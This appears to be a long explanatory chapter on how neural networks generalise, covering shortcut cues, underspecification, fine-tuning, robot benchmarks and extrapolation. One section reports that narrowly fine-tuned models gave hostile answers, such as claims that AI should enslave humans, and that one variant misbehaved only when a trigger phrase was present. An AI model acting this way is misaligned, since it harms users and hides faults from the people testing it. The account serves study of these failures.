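A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average in Waterbirds and 0% on the exceptions. After one pass through the training images, the network performed much like this rule, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. But its accuracy on new images from the worst group was only 60.0%, so it had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that covered them.

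### Why the easy cue wins

At each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, the program calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the average loss, then moves the number in the direction that lowers the loss. The numbers with the largest effect on the average loss therefore change fastest.

Imagine a tiny model with two adjustable weights, b and s:

score = b × background + s × shape

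A positive score means "waterbird". The background cue is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it points to the right answer in 95% of images. The shape cue is always right but faint, +0.2 for waterbirds and −0.2 for landbirds, because a bill takes up much less of the image than a lake. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially gives each answer a probability of 50%. With the standard loss for such a choice, each step changes a weight in proportion to the average, over all images, of

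(cue) × (probability the model gives to the wrong answer)

where the cue counts as positive if it points to the right answer and negative if it points to the wrong one. In the first step, this gives

- for b: 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45
- for s: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

So b grows 4.5 times as fast as s. Because the shape cue is also smaller than the background cue, the background's contribution to the score grows about 22 times as fast as the shape's.

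Soon the model gives a probability of about 95% to whichever answer the background suggests, so it gives the wrong answer a probability of 5% on ordinary images and 95% on exceptions. The change in b is now 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, so b stops growing. The change in s is 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019, about a fifth of what it was at the start, because learning the background cue has removed most of the errors that made s grow.

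With enough training, this tiny model would still come to rely on shape, because it has no other way to get the exceptions right. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions from accidental details of each photograph, which leaves hardly any error to strengthen the shape cue. The Waterbirds results fit this explanation, though a real network has millions of weights and its cues aren't fixed in advance.

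Geirhos and colleagues point to the same features of training. The usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent favours simple functions. They add that a network's design affects which rules are easy to learn. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, could not have learned that shortcut.

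More data of the same sort rarely helps. Training on a million photographs of cows on grass favours grass as a cue just as much as training on a thousand does.

### Equal test scores, different models

A shape rule would beat the background rule even on an ordinary Waterbirds test, because the background is wrong 5% of the time. In other cases, the shortcut improves the test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image. If so, a model must use them to get the best possible test score. That model would do badly in a clinic where it sees images before a doctor has marked them, and training it again would produce the same fault.

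D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures have a different cause, which they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. Arbitrary details of the procedure then determine which model the developer gets.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

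β − 1/D

where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious. If β is 0.5 and D is 4, the rate is 0.25 per day. If β is 0.3 and D is 20, it is also 0.25. Data from the first weeks fit both equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 53% in the second. The value at which the fitting program starts its search for D determines which forecast it returns.

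To look for the same problem in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that controls random choices such as the initial weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They then gave all the copies stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual inputs. Some inputs were standard test photographs with severe distortions, and others were ObjectNet photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

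| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in their accuracy was more than 20 times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its copies still varied far more on some of these tests than on ordinary photographs.

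But the differences between copies explain only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the average ResNet-50 by about 56 percentage points, and a typical copy was within a few points of that average. Most of the loss was common to all 50 copies, so choosing the best seed would not have prevented it. D'Amour and colleagues consider their method conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the models that could have fitted the data.

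Language models can also vary in which shortcuts they use. The same researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. Some copies therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, although they were about equally good at the task.

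### X-rays from other hospitals

In medicine, the incidental cue is often the hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on X-rays from the first two sources and tested it on new images from all three. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai combined, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

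The first figure was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The combined test was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any evidence from the lungs, would have reached 0.861. The images contained enough information to apply that rule, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, but most other parts of the image were also enough on their own.

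Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the misleading scores, because the researchers changed that difference while keeping the size and sources of the training set the same.

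Combining data from the hospitals may still have helped. In Indiana, the network trained on both sources did better than networks trained only on NIH data (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai data (0.756), but Indiana had just 39 positive cases, so these differences could be due to chance.

Using data from a single hospital would not have removed the problem either. For every test image from Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether it came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards.

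During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built training sets with an even stronger cue. They took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that identified the source also indicated the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays from publications and websites, and negative ones from the NIH archive. Their models did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images, which the team had expected to contain fewer coincidences, also did badly on the other dataset.

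To see what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that show left and right between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the markers and the edges of the image, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. A network could therefore learn genuine signs of COVID-19 from the X-rays.

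Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray beam's direction in both datasets, and either might be related to COVID-19 in both. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

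Underspecification adds to these difficulties. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. Their AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. If a company tests one copy on a new camera and later retrains the model, the test result may not hold for the retrained copy.

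These studies, from 2018 to 2020, show how a medical model can pass its tests and fail elsewhere, but they don't measure how often this happens with the products hospitals now use.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost to strange play

Go programs lose when an opponent steers the game into a kind of position that was rare in training, even though Go has no backgrounds or scanner marks and its rules are the same in training and in use. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned by playing against itself, so it trained mainly on positions that arise when both players have the same style.

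Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out without a computer's help.

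The best-known version is the cyclic attack, in which a group of stones forms a closed ring. Such rings were probably rare in self-play, because there is little reason to create them when a strong program plays a copy of itself. The program could therefore learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly every training game but fails on rings. The 97% comes from games against a program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often KataGo fails against ordinary opponents.

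Training on examples of the attack did not remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first trained the program on hand-constructed positions, the second alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them, and the third changed the network's design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack.

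These results suggest that the defended programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning what those rings had in common. Go is also a favourable setting for defences, because the rules are fixed and the programs are extremely strong on average. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise from fewer examples and that training needs to be more diverse.

### Features that a model has learned but hardly uses

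A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. The early layers of an image network turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, which might respond to rippling water or to a curved bill. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) kept the early layers fixed and retrained only the last one, using data in which the incidental cue no longer predicted the answer. This often restored accuracy on the group where it had been lowest.

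The last layer can't create features, so the features it receives must already have contained information about the bird. The tiny model with two weights shows how this can happen. After ordinary training, s is above zero but too small to outweigh b. Suppose both weights are then reset to zero and retrained on data in which water and land are equally common behind each type of bird. The first step gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 for b and 0.10 for s, as before, so only the shape weight grows.

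The Waterbirds failure therefore came largely from how the network weighted its features. But the repair requires examples that break the coincidence, so developers must know which coincidence to break or at least have data without it. The training pictures of stars and moons included no such examples. Retraining the last layer also can't help if the early layers don't represent the relevant feature, as may happen with something as new as the first e-scooter.

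Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained network, which may already have had useful features for recognising birds. The result therefore does not show that the network learned about birds from the Waterbirds images either.

The repair can also fail when the rare group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested last-layer retraining on images of coloured digits, where colour was the incidental cue. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell substantially when the make-up of the rare group differed between training and test. In a similar test on Waterbirds, most of the existing methods compared became noticeably less accurate when the mix of species in the rare group changed. A model that no longer relies on the lake may still depend on features of the particular waterbirds shown on land in its training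 images.

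## What carries over from pretraining and what narrow fine-tuning loses

Retraining only the last layer could repair the Waterbirds network because its earlier layers already contained useful features. Transfer learning also relies on features the model has already learned. How a fine-tuned model handles unusual cases depends on which features it learned in pretraining and how many of them still work after fine-tuning.

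### Transfer as the reuse of features

*How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how well features learned on one set of categories work on another. The researchers divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves and trained a network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half. Reusing the first two layers barely reduced accuracy, because early layers detect edges and patches of colour, which appear in any photograph. Freezing more layers reduced accuracy further, partly because later layers had specialised in the original categories. When the researchers let the copied layers continue training instead, the network became more accurate than one trained only on the new categories.

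A robot experiment in *ZimaBlue* (2026) shows how much broad data can help with unfamiliar conditions. The robot model is built on a video generator. Its developers trained four versions with different amounts of pretraining data, then gave all four the same final training on recordings of a robot arm. They tested each version on eight ordinary household tasks and on four tasks with glare, flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or extra objects.

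| Added pretraining data | Success on ordinary tasks | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| 6,000 hours of robot recordings | 57.9% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of first-person video | 82.9% | 35.0% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of first-person video | 87.9% | 57.5% |

The video included no record of a robot's movements, so the model could learn from it only how scenes look and change. Doubling the amount of video raised the success rate by 5 percentage points on the ordinary tasks and 22.5 in the altered scenes. The second gain is nine more successes in 40 trials, so its exact size is uncertain, but success in altered scenes rose with every addition of data.

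### A bound on the error after transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked what guarantee a developer can have when a model moves from one distribution to another. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, they call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For a yes-or-no task, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is how often the model is wrong on cases like its training data. The divergence d measures how differently rules can behave on the two distributions. Any two rules that this type of model could learn disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint rule, which is the single rule with the lowest such sum.

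The proof has three steps. Whenever the model gets a target case wrong, either the best joint rule also gets it wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. They can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 2%, ½d is 5% and λ is 3%, the target error can't exceed 10%.

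The λ term describes a limit that more source data cannot remove. If an empty street in Boston and one in Singapore look the same to a driving model, no single rule can choose the correct lane in both. In that case λ is large, even if the model drives perfectly in Boston.

The bound seldom gives a useful number because ½d is usually close to 1 for a large network. With the chest X-rays, for example, a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. One possible rule answers "yes" for one hospital's images and "no" for the other's, and another always answers "no". These rules disagree on nearly every image from the first hospital and hardly any from the second, so ½d is almost 1 and the bound doesn't rule out the model being wrong on every image. Calculating λ also requires correct answers for target cases, and a developer who had enough of those could measure the target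 error directly.

The formula still influenced how people train models. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained features so that a second network could not tell source from target, which reduces the divergence. Training features this way can also increase λ. If a third of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and hardly any of the other's do, features that look the same for both hospitals must discard some information about pneumonia. Zhao, Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*.

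### How fine-tuning distorts features

Useful features can stop working after fine-tuning even if the new training data do not contradict them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A tiny model shows the mechanism. Suppose it decides how much a car should slow down near roadworks:

feature = b₁ × cones + b₂ × barriers

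reduction in speed = v × feature

Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the feature counts cones and barriers equally. The correct speed reduction is 2 km/h per cone or barrier. A new output weight v starts at zero. The fine-tuning recordings contain cones but no barriers.

Gradient descent adjusts v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With small steps, it ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because no example contains a barrier, so changing b₂ would not affect the loss. The model now slows correctly for cones but by only 1.25 km/h for each barrier, although the recordings contained no evidence that barriers matter less. Training adjusted the output weight v to suit a feature that had changed for cones but not for barriers, which left v too small for barriers.

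In a real network, the features are long lists of numbers, so the mismatch can change the answer completely. Kumar and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in two-layer linear networks, where features change only in the directions that the fine-tuning data cover. They also compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer on ten image datasets with a distribution shift. Full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar kinds of images and 7 points less accurate on out-of-distribution ones. It was still more accurate where the shift was slight, such as on a newly collected set of ImageNet-like photographs.

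Their remedy is to train the output layer first, then the whole network. In the roadworks example, the first stage sets v to 2. The model then makes no errors on cones, so the second stage doesn't change b₁, and the model slows correctly for barriers too. On the ten datasets, this order was about 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on OOD ones. Like last-layer retraining, the method depends on good pretrained features.

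Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced WiSE-FT in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*. They worked with CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained to match images with captions from the web, and which can classify photographs from written category names without further training. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and averaged each weight with its original value:

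new weight = (1 − α) × pretrained weight + α × fine-tuned weight

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, with α = 0 giving the original and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. Averaging two unrelated networks would produce a useless model, but fine-tuning moves the weights a fairly short distance, and the models in between worked well. Compared with earlier fine-tuning methods, WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. The averaged model is no slower to run. The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task to some extent, and many robot models cannot.

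### Robot models tied to their training scenes

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, and often on recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. A common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of attempts.

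Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and tested ten models without retraining them. They report that success fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" changes. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position lowered success the most. For example, the success rate of Physical Intelligence's model π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a different starting position. New background textures lowered it only to 78.5%. But some of the changes were large. The camera, for instance, could move by up to 75 degrees around the scene.

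Rewording the instructions seemed to do little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models. To find out why, Fei and colleagues removed the instructions, and the model did about as well as before on the LIBERO tasks that involve picking up different objects. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task anyway. Each scene had come with only one task in training, so the scene was enough to choose the movement, and fine-tuning taught the model to rely on the scene instead of the instruction.

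Several models also succeeded with extra objects on the table but failed when the target object had moved. They had apparently learned where to reach in each scene and relied less on identifying the target.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, left the tasks alone and changed the robot's hardware and setup. They varied eleven things, including the camera mounts, the strength of the arm's movements, the height of the table and the wear on the gripper pads, each at five levels of severity. Across eight models, the average success rate was

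| Severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.591 | 0.509 |

The models' success fell very little at level 1, which twists the main camera by 2 degrees. Level 5 twists it by 25 degrees. The models therefore tolerate everyday drift, but their success falls steadily as the setup differs more from the one in the demonstrations.

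The models also hardly used the robots' reported arm position. Adding noise to it did not change how often they succeeded, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did just as well when the reported position was completely corrupted. OpenVLA-OFT could apparently locate the arm from the images, which made it robust to a faulty position sensor but more dependent on its cameras.

### Why the scores rose in 2026

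Several models from late 2026 do much better on LIBERO-Plus. A high score could mean that a model copes with new conditions, or that its developers trained it on the kinds of change the benchmark tests. Fei and colleagues themselves offer more than 20,000 training runs with such changes. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) report results for models fine-tuned only on standard LIBERO, and *ZimaBlue* reports results with and without the extra training.

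| Model | Fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus changes? | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues | No | 97.6% | 67.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues | Yes | not given | 79.5% |
| ABot-M0, Ma and colleagues | No | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | No | 99.0% | 82.5% |
| *ZimaBlue* | No | not given | 86.7% |
| *ZimaBlue* | Yes | not given | 92.0% |

The newer models therefore reached 80% to 87% without fine-tuning on the benchmark's own changes, and models trained on demonstrations with a fixed camera and starting position no longer necessarily fail when these change. But the models may have seen similar changes in pretraining. ZimaBlue's developers randomly cropped the pretraining videos and altered their brightness and colours, which resembles the benchmark's changes in lighting. Most of these figures also come from the models' own developers. *ΔWAM*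 (2026) reports 87.8% overall, which looks too high because its results for the seven kinds of change average about 83% when weighted by the number of test cases of each kind.

The averages also hide persistent weaknesses. ZimaBlue succeeded 58.1% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 98.0% under altered lighting. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model that averaged 69.2% but fell from 80.4% on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale to 53.3% on the hardest.

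Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus changes raised ZimaBlue's success rate with a moved camera from 58.1% to 95.4%. Its success rate with a different starting position fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, and it also did slightly worse with reworded instructions and rearranged objects. Cui and colleagues found that the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus changes coped better than the original when they moved or turned the main camera. Training on altered views didn't help when they rotated the direction in which the arm carried out its commands, a miscalibration that leaves the images unchanged. The retrained version then succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the original.

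Comparing models by how much their success rates drop, instead of by their final success rates, can mislead. *CaPtain* (2026) describes a system that writes code to control the robot and never trained on LIBERO demonstrations. On LIBERO-Plus, it kept 90% of its standard success rate, while most fine-tuned models in the paper's comparison kept between 20% and 87%. But its standard success rate was 73.8%, so it succeeded only about 66% of the time on LIBERO-Plus.

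### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The fine-tuning described so far in this section is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce examples of correct answers or movements. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts. Some researchers think this difference determines whether a model learns a general skill or only the examples.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In a card game, it had to make 24 from four cards using arithmetic. Jacks, queens and kings each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, it learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

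| Success under the new rule (text versions) | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, each step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The drop to 1.3% could mean that the model had forgotten how to navigate or that it merely kept answering "north", since either would score close to zero. The training examples had always used the same rule, so during supervised fine-tuning the model could answer correctly without using the part of the prompt that stated it. The robots that ignored their instructions had the same problem. Chu and colleagues also needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because the base model did not reliably answer in a usable format.

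Later studies trace much of the difference to how researchers do supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) varied the instructions in the training examples of the card game and of a box-pushing puzzle, so that the model had to read them. Supervised fine-tuning then generalised well to new instructions. When the examples also included worked reasoning, it matched or beat reinforcement learning, including on harder versions of the tasks.

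Training length matters too, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found that performance under the card game's new rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered much of the loss, unless the supervised stage had gone on too long. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) studied models that learned from long worked solutions and found that performance in other subjects often fell at first and then recovered with more training. Stopping during the dip would make it look as if supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise. Training on verified solutions helped, while training on poor ones did broad harm. Stronger base models picked up methods such as backtracking from a simple arithmetic game, while weaker ones copied the length of the solutions.

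The two studies trained on different material. A model trained on short answers to one narrow game learns little beyond that game, so further training mostly fits it to the game's quirks. Long solutions contain methods that work on other tasks, which may be why more training on them can help.

Reinforcement learning may still preserve more of the base model, because it learns from answers the model already sometimes produces and so tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Supervised examples can be very different from the model's own answers, so training on them may change its behaviour much more. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the amount a model forgets depends on how far its answers on the new task move from the original model's. In a small experiment, they constructed supervised examples that solved the task while keeping this distance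 as small as possible. A model trained on those examples forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance matters more than the type of training.

Results from robotics are also mixed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a general reasoning model on LIBERO by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. They compared it with π0's successor, π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of the same tasks. On new tasks in familiar scenes, their model succeeded 57.4% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 0.75% of the time. Their model also kept its scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision.

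The gap is very large, but the type of training is only one possible cause. Tang and colleagues started from a different base model, which reasons in words before each movement and chooses gripper positions that separate software then reaches. They also took the π0.5 results from other publications. π0.5 was still much better at the standard tasks, with about 97% success compared with 74.4%, and at tasks with reworded instructions or objects that looked different.

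*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to one model, a planner that gives commands to a separate robot model. The planner scored 19.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark it had not trained on, before training, 66.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and 72.2% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped with every kind of change in the benchmark, but supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of the improvement.

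### When narrow training spreads too far

The fine-tuned models above mostly failed to apply what they had learned beyond a narrow setting. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrow training can also have broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes, without any warning to the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the model's answers were then harmful or hostile. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

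In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, so the model must have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In another version, the code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would not have revealed the misalignment.

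The reuse of features can explain this too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that fine-tuning such models on bad answers strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. A general tendency of this kind fits the insecure code and already exists from pretraining, so gradient descent can strengthen it instead of learning a separate rule for code. Everything else that uses the feature then changes as well. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how strongly the model used the feature without erasing the alternatives.

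In the roadworks example, fine-tuning didn't change the weight for barriers, but the model's response to barriers changed because the output weight was shared. The persona result is similar because the fine-tuning data determine which weights change, but the effects reach every input that depends on those weights. A developer who tests only the task in the fine-tuning data will miss both kinds of damage.

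### Comparison with people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regards weak generalisation as the most fundamental problem with current AI. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who also does well after only 100 hours. He also suggested that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with public tests in mind, which would make the models look more generally capable than they are.

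He was giving an expert's impression rather than a measurement, and experiments that compare people with models have more mixed results. Geirhos and colleagues tested both on distorted photographs in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Networks trained on one kind of distortion became better than people at recognising objects under it, but remained very poor with others. For instance, training on images speckled with black and white dots did not help with another kind of grainy noise that looks much the same to people. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021) reported that the best networks, many of them trained on far larger collections of images, matched or beat people on most of 17 sets of unusual images. Broad training data removed most of the human advantage in accuracy on this type of task, though the networks still made different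 mistakes from people.

People's advantage is easier to see when they learn a new skill from a few examples. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization from a Brief Tutorial with Explanatory Feedback*, taught adults who did not know Sudoku a technique for solving it, using practice puzzles that covered only a narrow range of cases. Most of those who mastered the technique did so within ten puzzles, and they could then apply it to puzzles outside that range. A network trained on only ten puzzles, with no pretraining, would have no chance of doing the same.

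But fewer than half of the participants mastered the technique, and those who did were more likely to have completed algebra and geometry at school. They also received explanations, not just correct answers. The fast learners drew on years of earlier learning, much as a pretrained model draws on its pretraining, so their success required more than the ten puzzles.

Sutskever anticipated part of this objection. He argued that evolution could have given people a head start in vision and movement, but hardly in mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people must have a better way of learning in general. He also pointed out that teenagers learning to drive can tell how badly they are doing without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. The Sudoku experiment doesn't show whether that ability comes from a better learning method or from prior learning, because its participants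 had both.

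## Interpolation, extrapolation and tasks unlike the training data

Interpolation means predicting within the region that the training examples cover, and extrapolation means predicting beyond it. Researchers define that region in different ways, and under one common definition neural networks hardly ever interpolate. Critics often say that networks "only interpolate", but whether this is true depends on the definition used. If the claim is right, a network should do well on cases that lie between familiar ones and badly on everything else.

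### The convex hull

That definition uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins that mark the examples. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training examples, with no negative weights.

Suppose a driving model receives only two numbers, its speed and the gap to the car ahead, and has three training examples:

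- A: 20 km/h, 10 m
- B: 60 km/h, 10 m
- C: 20 km/h, 50 m

The hull is the triangle with corners A, B and C. A new case at 30 km/h with a gap of 20 m equals ½A + ¼B + ¼C, so it lies inside. A case at 50 km/h with a gap of 40 m lies outside because it would need a negative weight on A (−½A + ¾B + ¾C), even though the examples include lower and higher speeds and shorter and longer gaps.

With more than a few numbers per case, nearly every new case lies outside. Each number is another chance to be extreme. If a developer has 1,000 examples and draws one more from the same distribution, the new one has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being the highest or lowest of all on any given number. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If these varied independently, the chance that a new photograph would set no record on any of them would be

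(999/1001)^3072 ≈ 0.2%

A photograph lies outside the convex hull of the training data if even one of its pixels is a record, meaning brighter or darker than the same pixel in every training photograph. Real pixels vary together, so records are less common than they would be if pixels varied independently. A photograph with no records can still lie outside the hull, like the car at 50 km/h.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point probably falls inside the convex hull of the examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2) ÷ d of them. That threshold is about 670,000 examples for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. These numbers are rough because the theorem is exact only in the limit of very large d.

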